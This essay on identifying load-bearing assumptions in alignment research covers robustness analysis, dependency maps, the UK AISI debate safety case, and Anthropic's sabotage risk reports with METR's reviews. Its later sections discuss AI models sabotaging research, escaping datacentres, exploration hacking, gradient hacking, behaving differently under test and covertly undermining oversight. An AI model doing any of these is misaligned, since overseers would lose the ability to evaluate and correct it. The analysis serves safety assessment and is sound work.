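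Shared assumptions can escape notice for years. Wimsatt describes a case involving group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. By 1978, biologists had published a dozen mathematical models, and almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Because the models made different simplifications, their agreement looked like strong evidence.

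The biologist Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection could overpower individual selection under a wide range of conditions. When he went back to the models, he found five common but unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect on selection.

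Both supporters and sceptics of group selection built these models. Wimsatt thinks the assumptions seemed natural to them because they shared a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. An alignment team that recruits reviewers who disagree with each other may likewise fail to get independent checks, since the reviewers may disagree about the conclusion and still simplify the problem in the same way.

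Philosophers also dispute what kind of independence is needed. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that the usual definitions, which rely on statistical independence, don't capture it. On the account he prefers, a second test adds support if it can rule out an explanation of the first result that the first test left open. For example, a model that passes an honesty test may be honest or may have recognised the test. Ten more tests in the same format would add little, but a disguised test could help distinguish the two explanations.

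### Claims that become costly to revise

Wimsatt's second concept, generative entrenchment, applies to claims that people have built a great deal on. Soler and colleagues define an entrenched element as one that plays an almost foundational role in producing many other parts of a science, so that scientists would find it very hard to proceed without it. The more people build on a claim, the more they would have to redo if they gave it up.

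Suppose the team assumes early on that a dishonest model will show signs of dishonesty in its written reasoning. It labels thousands of examples on that basis, trains a monitor on the labels, and uses the monitor to choose between training methods. In the first week, the team could have dropped the assumption with almost no extra work. Two years later, it may have no more evidence for the assumption than it had at the start, but dropping it would mean relabeling the examples, retraining the monitor and reconsidering every choice it made with the monitor's help.

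An entrenched claim is easy to mistake for a well-supported one, because people treat both as settled. Dewar describes how the assumptions behind a successful plan can become so embedded in an organisation's standard procedures and culture that eventually nobody can challenge them, because everyone accepts them. A team can check whether a claim is merely entrenched by asking what evidence it would cite if none of its work depended on the claim.

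How much a team must redo also depends on whether its later results have other support. When a claim fails, doubt spreads to everything derived from it, but Wimsatt points out that it stops at results with independent support. For example, if experts had also checked the monitor's verdicts against cases of known sabotage, the team could keep using the monitor after giving up the assumption behind its labels. A team that has to build on an uncertain claim can limit how much it may have to redo by finding separate support for the results it will rely on most.

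### When a prediction fails

So far, the team has supposed that a claim is false and worked out what follows. In practice, it more often sees an unexpected result and has to work out which claim is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. To get a prediction from it, they also need other assumptions, such as ones about the instruments and conditions. If the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

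Suppose the team tests whether good behaviour carries over, and the model fails. Good behaviour may not carry over, the judges may have marked good answers as bad, or the tasks may have been unfair. A team that wants to use the fast method can always blame the judges or the tasks.

When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, de Kleer's system records the whole set as a "nogood", meaning that its members can't all be true. De Kleer had earlier worked on a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. It started by assuming that every component worked, and compared the measurements this predicted with the real ones. A mismatch narrowed the fault to a set of components, and the best next measurement was the one that would reveal most about them. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) extended the approach to devices in which several parts have failed.

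Research teams can also narrow down a fault with further tests, if those tests rely on different premises. Wimsatt credits the philosopher Clark Glymour with this point. Suppose, for example, that the team starts with a 20% probability that good behaviour does not carry over, a 10% probability that the judges are wrong and a 10% probability that the tasks are unfair. For simplicity, suppose also that these are independent and that the model fails the test whenever at least one of them is true.

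| Evidence | Probability that good behaviour does not carry over |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% |
| One failed test | 57% |
| Two failed tests, same judges but new tasks | 70% |
| Two failed tests, new judges and new tasks | 87% |

After one failure, there is still a 43% chance that good behaviour carries over and the test was flawed. A second failure with the same judges is less informative than one with new judges, because one bad panel could explain both results. So hiring a second panel may be a better use of money than writing more tasks.

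### Hard cases

Some claims support the team's confidence without affecting its choice. Suppose a new study raises the probability of carry-over from 0.8 to 0.9. If the study turns out to be flawed, the probability goes back to 0.8 and the fast method is still the better choice, so the study is not load-bearing for that choice. It would be load-bearing for the conclusion that the team is at least 85% confident in carry-over. A team that calls a claim load-bearing therefore has to say for which conclusion. In documents that conclude with a level of risk, such as Anthropic's risk reports, evidence that affects only confidence can be load-bearing.

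A conclusion can also rest on several such claims together. If the figure of 0.8 depends partly on three modest findings that each add 0.04, the team would still prefer the fast method without any one of them, because the probability would be 0.76. Without two of them, it would be 0.72, which is just low enough for the team to switch.

A claim can matter a great deal to an organisation without being load-bearing. The Army's doctrine assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and the Army had spent heavily preparing to do so. But it would have operated in the same way if it had to fight alone in some conflict. Dewar and colleagues therefore did not count the assumption as important in their sense, though they stressed that fighting alongside allies was important in the ordinary sense. Similarly, an alignment team might have good reasons to spend most of its budget on a question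 that its current decision does not depend on, but it should not cite that decision as one of them.

Other claims in a plan support no part of it. When RAND applied its method to a later, still incomplete Army plan, Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) added a step that linked each assumption to the actions it was meant to justify. An assumption with no link meant that the Army had yet to specify an action. In a research agenda, an unlinked claim might also mean that someone has yet to decide what to do about it, so the team should ask before deleting it.

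The method fails on a plan that contains no hard choices. Dewar and colleagues tried it on a ranked list of everything the Army would modernise with unlimited money, and found only very general assumptions. The list covered almost any future, so hardly anything could show it to be wrong. The same would be true of an alignment agenda that lists every worthwhile problem. The claims it rests on appear only once the team has to choose which problems to leave out.

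The hardest claims to test are those that nobody has stated. A conclusion rests on a claim if it would change if the claim were false, whether or not anyone has written the claim down. The example team has been assuming that the company will let it switch to the slow method if the test goes badly. If a release date makes that impossible, even an accurate test would not help the team choose a method.

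Dewar and colleagues look for unstated assumptions by examining the choices in a plan. A decision to stress attack over defence reveals more than a promise to produce excellent soldiers, because every army wants excellent soldiers, while stressing attack makes sense only if the world has certain features. To show that a plan depends on an unstated claim, they list the parts of the plan that would suffer if the claim were false and check whether the planners have discussed what they would do in that case.

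Dewar also recommends showing outsiders the list of assumptions and telling them that these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of. This invites the outsiders to add assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical ones are found this way.

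## Maps of what alignment conclusions depend on

Unlike a list, a dependency map shows how the claims an agenda relies on support one another. It draws each claim as a node and each relation between claims as an arrow. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew an early map of alignment in 2019, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project expanded it in 2021 and 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute later built trees of forecasting questions, UK AISI diagrammed a single safety argument, and the alignment researcher Gunnar Zarncke mapped how the field's open problems connect. The arrows in these maps mean different things, and a team that mistakes a loose association for a logical proof may defer the wrong question.

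| Map | What a node stands for | What an arrow means |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Shah, 2019 | A disputed hypothesis, or an approach or scenario that it bears on | One node is evidence for or against the other, or relates to it more loosely |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risks, 2021–2022 | An uncertain hypothesis or quantity, or a group of them | Learning about one changes the probability of the other |
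| Conditional trees, 2024 | A future event that may or may not happen | The probability of what follows, given the answer |
| Debate safety case, 2025 | A claim, argument, piece of evidence or objection | One node supports the other, or would undermine it |
| Zarncke, 2026 | A proposition that has to hold for an open problem to be solved | One proposition entails the other, or forms part of it |

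### Mapping a disagreement

The first two maps mainly show cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view on a larger question. To find one, you ask people what they would have to learn to change their minds. In a dispute, you look for a question whose answer could bring the two sides closer together, and study it.

Suppose one member of the example team favours the fast training method and another favours the slow one. If both say that the test on expert-judged tasks could change their minds, running it may end the argument. But if the second member would oppose the fast method even after a pass, because she expects the next model to behave differently, the test is not a crux for her. The team should then find out what would change her mind before running the test.

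A claim can be load-bearing in an argument without being a crux for the person making the argument. People often defend a conclusion with arguments other than the ones that persuaded them, so refuting those arguments may not change their view.

Cottier and Shah published their map in August 2019. It covers key and controversial hypotheses and how they relate, according to *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019), an announcement by CHAI, the research centre where Shah was a doctoral student. The two researchers collected the hypotheses from talks and essays, then asked colleagues for comments. One box concerns whether today's machine learning can scale up to human-level ability, and another concerns whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly.

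The map helps show that disagreements about methods may come from disagreements about facts. Someone who doubts that machine learning will scale has a reason to do foundational research instead of experiments on current models. Someone who expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities has less reason to rely on trial and error, since there may be little time to correct mistakes.

Some arrows in the diagram are labeled "Defer" rather than "Yes" or "No". For example, some researchers think the concept of an AI "agent" is too unclear for anyone to say whether the first human-level AI will be one, so they would defer that question until the concept is clearer.

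Cottier and Shah warned readers not to follow the arrows blindly, because the reasoning behind them is open to dispute. They also left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among safety researchers, such as the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. That is sensible in a map of disagreements, but it makes the map a poor tool for finding shared assumptions. The biologists who modelled group selection could have mapped all their disputes and still left out the assumptions that misled them.

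*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to turn the 2019 diagram into a working model. The MTAIR team drew on published work and conversations with experts to build modules on subjects such as hardware progress, routes to human-level AI, the effect of safety research, and ways things could go wrong. An arrow between two variables means that information about the first changes the probability of the second. The first does not have to cause the second. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm but does not cause it.

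The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and run the model many times with values drawn at random from those estimates, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Users could then have changed an assumption and seen the effect on the probability of a catastrophe, which would have been a direct way to find the claims that the model's conclusions depend on. But Aryeh Englander, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the team had not got to much of the quantitative part or to the formal questioning of experts.

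Part of the difficulty was conceptual. For instance, the team wanted to know whether "mesa-optimisers" (trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective) would emerge. Researchers disagreed about what the term covers, so they would have been estimating the probabilities of different things. People who were not already worried about mesa-optimisers might have been unable to give a useful answer, which would have biased the results. The team therefore started with a simpler exercise, in which people sort cards with technical terms on them into piles and explain their choices. By late 2021 it had tried this only on its own members.

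Building such a model by hand is also slow. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to extract claims and probabilities from written arguments and assemble them into a Bayesian network. Each node in the network has a probability for every combination of answers at the nodes that feed into it. Meyer reports that this cut weeks of work to minutes, but that the extraction is imperfect and the validation preliminary.

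Someone still has to check the numbers, however people produce them. A chapter of Meyer's thesis, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, breaks down an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. It lists six premises with probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65, which multiply to about 6.4%, but it gives the overall risk as about 5%.

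### Measuring how far an answer would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute took a narrower approach that did produce numbers. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. They then named events, usually one for each of three dates, that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The result is a conditional tree that branches on whether each event happens, with a revised probability of extinction at the end of each path.

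The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with fixed rules for deciding the answer. One expert worried about AI locking many people out of control over their own lives. The resulting question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do at least one of several specific things, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

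Eight superforecasters gave quick ratings of all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They later rated a selection much more carefully, at about 20 minutes per question. To measure how informative a question was, the researchers calculated how far its answer would be expected to move each person's estimate of extinction. Let U be extinction by 2100 and c the event in the question. The value of information is

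VOI(c) = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a new probability q and an old probability p, it is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who is already almost certain about U cannot expect to learn much, so the researchers divided by the most that person could learn. This maximum is the entropy of U, which measures the person's uncertainty before learning anything:

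H(U) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Percentage of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI(c) / H(U)

Knowing for certain whether extinction will happen would score 100%, and a question that changes nothing scores zero.

One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and that of the 2030 event at only 0.5%. If the event happened, however, this person would raise the probability of extinction to 10%. If it did not, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%. The score is therefore

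(0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015) ÷ 0.0079 ≈ 25%

The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few ratings that the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The highest-scoring question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world responding effectively, and even it scored only 6.3%.

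The nine-fold result is weaker evidence for the method than it sounds. Most of the 13 questions had done well in the first round of ratings or were picked because the two camps disagreed about them, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The platforms were also not trying to find informative questions. The result depends heavily on the superforecaster who scored the 2030 event at 25%. Without that person, the event's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. This one answer supplies more than a third of the combined score of the seven interview questions that resolve by 2030. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real body of opinion, which is a fair point but also a reason to ask more people.

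How informative a question is also depends on who is answering. The researchers surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, with four to six of them rating each question. The question these experts found most informative was whether the world would still lack an aligned human-level AI in 2070. It scored 14.7% among the experts and 0.37% among superforecasters. The two groups also started with very different estimates of the probability of extinction, about 17% on average for the experts and 0.25% for the superforecasters.

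For disputes like this, McCaslin and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. A question can be informative to both people and still score zero if the answer would shift their views in parallel, leaving them as far apart as before. The score is negative if the answer would drive them further apart. A high value of discrimination is useful for a team that wants to end an argument, but a team that wants to learn about the world may do better with a question that moves everyone the same way.

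Neither measure includes payoffs, so neither shows how much an answer would improve a decision. Suppose a study has a one-in-three chance of raising the team's probability of carry-over from 0.8 to 0.9, and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 0.75. It would score 3.4%, about as much as the second-best question in the superforecasters' survey. But the fast method is better at any probability above about 0.73, so neither result would change the choice of method, and the study has no value for that decision.

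Suppose the team starts at 0.74, and a different study would move it to 0.76 or 0.72 with even odds. The study would score only 0.2%, but it would be worth 2 on the scale used earlier because the team would switch methods at 0.72. A team that ranked these studies by how much they would change its beliefs would fund the less valuable one.

The probabilities may also be unreliable. Some forecasters first gave answers that contradicted one another, and the researchers had to ask them to revise. When seven superforecasters later considered combinations of events, two of them gave estimates of extinction roughly four times as high as in the main survey, one rising from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that such estimates have little empirical evidence behind them and encourages analysts to describe uncertainty in other ways as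 well.

A question's value also changes over time. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces some of the forecasts on questions that McCaslin and colleagues posted on public platforms. Forecasters on one platform gave a 95% chance that before 2050 developers would shut down an AI system for seeking power, compared with the superforecasters' average of 38% in the original survey. If someone already considers an event 95% likely, its happening can multiply their estimate of extinction by at most 1.05. Most of what they could learn would come from the event not happening. The rated questions begin to resolve in 2030, so the researchers can't check until then whether people change their minds as they predicted they would.

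The interviews are useful even without the scores. Several experts said that the format made them think in new ways, and an hour was enough to produce their trees. Writing 75 precise questions and persuading people to rate them took more work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, which would make the method practical for a small team.

### Drawing one safety argument

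A safety case starts from a conclusion someone wants to defend and works backwards to the evidence. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl and three colleagues at UK AISI did this for the AI research agent described earlier, using a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Each claim breaks down into smaller claims, with an argument for why the smaller ones are enough. Every branch should end in evidence, such as a proof or experimental results.

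The four main claims are more precise than their plain-English versions suggest:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. This means that neither debater could do much better by changing its overall strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
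4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in each run. Suppose successful sabotage requires 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. Developers should then expect about one bad action per run, far too few for sabotage. The sketch assumes the worst about what each error does, so the argument holds even if errors are harmful, provided the runs are separate. Over 30 runs, developers should expect about 30 bad actions, which would be enough if the agent could coordinate them. The plan is therefore to reset the agent and its datacentre after every run.

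The diagram also contains defeaters, which are possible facts that, if true, would make the evidence for a claim wrong or insufficient. Examples include the agent interfering with the reset, subtle sabotage over a long period through statements that mislead without being false, and training settling on a mediocre strategy instead of reaching the equilibrium. Defeaters serve the same purpose as the negation test, but they also specify how the claim could fail.

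Engineers can deal with a defeater by finding evidence against it, or by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer matters. If they can do neither completely, a residual doubt remains. In good assurance practice, they record the doubt, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it could do, and explain why they are willing to accept it. Someone with the authority to accept the risk can then decide whether that explanation is good enough.

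Buhl and colleagues set aside the defeater of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, because they assume that the agent is not extremely superhuman. A developer who used the argument for a real system would have to support that assumption, and any remaining chance that the system could manipulate its training would be a residual doubt. If the developer later trained a much more capable system, the original reason for accepting that doubt would no longer hold.

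Buhl and colleagues left the evidence box blank for two claims in their diagram. The first, which they call mostly a hunch, is that if training goes wrong, the main cause will be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. The second is a stability claim, that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate will not change its overall result. Nobody has yet given a reason to accept the risk in either case, so these gaps don't count as residual doubts.

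From these gaps they derive five areas for research:

- **Debate protocols.** Researchers need rules under which a dishonest debater cannot win with arguments too tangled to refute, and ideally rules that do not require stability.
- **Experiments on debate.** Most earlier experiments used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates. Researchers also need to know which systematic mistakes human judges make.
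- **Exploration hacking.** Nobody yet knows how serious the problem is or how to rule it out reliably.
- **High-stakes uses.** The argument covers only settings in which a few errors cannot cause great harm.
- **From honesty to alignment.** An agent that answers questions honestly may not act well when it does alignment research.

The fourth area shows why a diagram is more useful than a list. If a single error could be disastrous, the fourth claim fails, and so does the third, because correcting the agent through further training would come too late. Two of the four main claims share the assumption that the stakes are low, so a developer who wanted to use the agent for something more dangerous would need new arguments for both.

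Buhl and colleagues say that this map formed the basis of the alignment section of UK AISI's 2025 research agenda. The diagram does not rank the five areas, because it contains no costs and no estimates of how likely each claim is to fail. Each claim in it is either true or false, though Buhl and colleagues would prefer probabilities in a real safety case. They do say that exploration hacking is a major gap and that getting reliable human judgements will be among the hardest parts.

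The diagram is also limited to defeaters that somebody has thought of. To address this, the sketch adds claims that its lists of problems are complete, supported by threat modelling and attempts to break the argument. Reviewers can then see where to look, but a shared blind spot could still go unnoticed.

Feakins and colleagues object that alignment safety cases generally leave out too much of the engineering practice they are named after. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce them. Alignment researchers have mostly presented theirs as a justification for deploying a system that already exists. The criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because Buhl and colleagues wrote it before the system had been built and used the sketch to decide what to study. But their treatment of hazards is thin. They name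 three ways the agent could cause unacceptable harm (sabotaging research, smuggling out malicious code and escaping from the datacentre) and work through only the first.

### Turning open problems into propositions

Zarncke's map covers much more of the field. In 2026 he set out to check a complaint that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. With help from language models, he collected research agendas and compared them with a list of open problems in a large table. He then tried to restate each problem as a true-or-false claim, which he calls a bridge, and graphed how the bridges depend on one another.

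Having to write propositions showed that some categories were vague. "Corrigibility", for example, usually refers to people's ability to correct or shut down an AI system. Zarncke split it into two propositions, one that this ability survives when the system is under pressure and one that the channel people use to check the system is trustworthy. The distinction matters because every reading on one component might look fine while another component bypasses it. A team that made progress on only one proposition could wrongly report progress on both.

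The table had few entries under some problems, including how an AI system could trust a successor it cannot fully verify. Such gaps might suggest where to start work, but Zarncke noted that an empty cell could also mean that researchers no longer need to solve the problem, or that he had misclassified their work.

Zarncke wrote part of his model in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true of real AI systems. Most of the bridges in the model are axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The bridges are the open problems, so proving the steps between them doesn't answer the hardest questions.

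A commenter who read the code objected that some of the theorems were trivial. One theorem was that the truth wins a debate over a logical formula if both sides play perfectly and the judge, who checks only the last piece the debaters reach, is right about that piece. The commenter pointed out that this judge could quickly evaluate the whole formula without any debate. Another theorem, about a judge's error leading to a false verdict, covered only one constructed example in which both the judge and the result were wrong. A third amounted to simple inequalities between whole numbers, with variable names borrowed from debate.

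Zarncke accepted most of this. He agreed that the first theorem only restates the rules of a small game and is not a crux for alignment. He also agreed that he should not have presented the example as a general theorem, that the third theorem's name was misleading, and that he had not reproduced the original theoretical result about debate, which concerns judges with limited computing power. He still argued that one example is enough to disprove the claim that debate guarantees the truth even when the judge is wrong. That's correct, but few people would make that claim. The debate sketch already treats the reliability of human judges as a separate claim, with its own defeaters.

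On 22 August 2026, after this and other feedback, Zarncke revised the table, the graph and the evidence behind them. In the first version, coherent extrapolated volition seemed to bypass five other cruxes. This is the idea of building AI around what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zarncke no longer sees it as a separate route, so anyone who had deferred those five cruxes because of the first graph would have had to reopen them.

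Zarncke also cautioned that researchers may not need to study the propositions in their logical order. Suppose the example team wants to catch sabotage by reading the model's written reasoning. This works only if the reasoning is accurate and people notice signs of sabotage in it. Accuracy seems to come first, since there is little point in reading an inaccurate record. But the team might do better to test the readers first if that would take one month and have a 50% chance of showing that they miss too much, while checking accuracy would take ten months and have a 20% chance of showing that the reasoning is not accurate enough.

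If the team studies accuracy first, it needs the second study only if the first succeeds, so the expected time is 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8 months. If it tests the readers first, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 months. Either way it learns whether the safeguard can work, so it should test the readers first. It can plant signs of sabotage in sample texts and see whether people find them, which doesn't require knowing how accurate the model's real reasoning is.

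## Which claims carry Anthropic's risk assessments

The debate sketch was about a hypothetical AI agent. Anthropic has since published similar arguments about models it was already using, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of them. Anthropic revised its argument between reports, so readers can compare the claims it relied on in 2025 with those it relied on less than a year later.

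### Nine pathways and three claims

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which will require such an argument for models above a certain level of capability. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in misaligned ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a target set in advance.

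They considered nine pathways to catastrophe, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists. In some, the model damages Anthropic's own work, for example by putting too little effort into safety research or corrupting the data used to train later models. In others, it escapes the company's control or interferes with decisions in a major government. Three general claims weigh against all nine pathways:

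1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially if they take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

If one of these claims is wrong, another may still limit the risk. A model with dangerous goals can do little harm if it can't carry out a complex plan, and a capable model is less worrying if it has no such goals. Bowman and colleagues still did not think the general claims were enough, so they also examined each pathway separately.

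### How METR tested the argument

Early in its review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on. One was that Anthropic knew of no special reason to think the model's evaluation results were misleading. Another was that Anthropic had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentations, but managed to interview only one before publishing.

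The checklist exposed at least one doubtful assumption. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR then graded its objections by their effect on the conclusion that sabotage risk was low. A minor issue was very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about one of the supporting claims but did not change the conclusion. A critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the published version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues.

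METR raised a minor issue with the first general claim. It thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if run in a very expensive way, such as by taking a vote over 1,000 attempts, which would make the claim about tens of minutes too strong. But METR thought that even a model that could do hour-long tasks would be far too weak to pose a sabotage risk, so the conclusion didn't depend on the exact figure.

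A significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed for two of the pathways, sabotaging particular safety projects and corrupting training data. METR called this potentially load-bearing, because a model that is unreliable at complex tasks might still manage simple ones.

The other two significant issues were that Opus 4 might have misaligned tendencies that its written reasoning did not reveal, and that it might behave differently when it recognised a test. METR did not think either issue affected the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited. The grades therefore apply only to that model, and the same issues could be critical for a much more capable one.

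METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical to the conclusion. For the first general claim, Anthropic had cited evaluation results, informal early tests and the model's continuity with its predecessors, without saying how much each contributed. It had also cited how easily people could trick the model into misbehaving, which METR considered barely any evidence about the model's reliability. A reader who learned that one piece of evidence was flawed would not know whether to reconsider the conclusion. METR graded the omission as minor, but it would be a bigger problem for a team using the report to decide what to study next.

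### From three claims to eight

The first claim of 2025 would eventually stop being true, because later models would work unaided for longer. METR advised Anthropic to find ways to establish upper bounds on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) began instead with a claim about prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models even on purpose. Its second claim rested on tests of the models' alignment. A separate report that month covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the sabotage report's evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

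In an April update on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low. It published another full report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. The most capable models in the report were Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally.

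The August argument begins by dividing up the risk. It keeps eight of the nine original pathways and drops leaks meant to harm the developer. Risk from these eight pathways, if nobody engineered the misalignment on purpose, is the covered risk. Anthropic divides it among three kinds of misalignment:

- **Known** misalignment is any kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- **Unknown, severe and pervasive** misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
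- **Unknown, severe and context-dependent** misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

"Severe" means that the misalignment could contribute to one of the eight pathways. The risk from each kind is the product of three factors:

risk = P × H × U

Most of the eight claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) support one of three factors: P, the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs; H, the expected harm if it occurs and nobody prevents any of that harm; and U, the fraction of the harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent.

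| Claim | What Anthropic claims | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Several of the other claims |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | H for known misalignment |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | P for pervasive misalignment |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | P × H for context-dependent misalignment |
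| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | U for both kinds |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | U for pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Low risk outside the eight pathways |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Low risk from sabotage by people or other AI systems during development |

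In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the division is true by definition, but doubts that it is a useful way to think about the problem, since nobody can measure the factors directly. Still, the division shows where each claim matters. Known misalignment is likely, because Anthropic has already seen examples, so that part of the estimate depends on Claims 2 and 5. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic gives no separate estimate of the harm and only modest assurance that the company could prevent it, so that part depends mostly on Claim 3.

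The total risk is the sum of its parts, so it can't be smaller than the largest part. Anthropic's claims imply that the covered risk is very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" because it was unsure of the argument. Mowshowitz agrees with that choice and adds that Claim 8 would require it anyway, since Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Better evidence for Claim 3 would therefore not be enough to return the overall rating to "very low".

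### Why so much depends on Claim 1

A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and correct its models. Claim 1 sets none of the factors in the calculation, but several other claims rely on Anthropic having looked for severe misalignment and found none. That is good evidence only if Anthropic would have found such misalignment if it existed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

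Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely and pervasively misaligned. A round of checks would reveal this 90% of the time if the model lacks strong covert capabilities, but only 10% of the time if it has them. The checks never raise a false alarm. If Claim 1 is true and the checks find nothing, the probability of misalignment falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

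If Claim 1 is false, the same clean result lowers it only to about 9.1%.

An assessor who is 90% confident in Claim 1 ends up with a probability of about 2.0%. A second clean round, independent of the first apart from the model's abilities, lowers this to 1.0%, but a third lowers it only to 0.8%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the possibility that the model has strong covert capabilities, which more rounds of the same checks do little to rule out. If the assessor instead stopped after two rounds and found evidence that justified 99% confidence in Claim 1, the probability would fall to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing Claim 1 can be worth more than repeating the checks that depend on it.

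Claim 3 has less support than it appears to, for the same reason. Anthropic gives four arguments for it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training that these models received, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic doesn't intend any one of them to show by itself that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". But the first and last both assume that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment, so both fail if that assumption is wrong.

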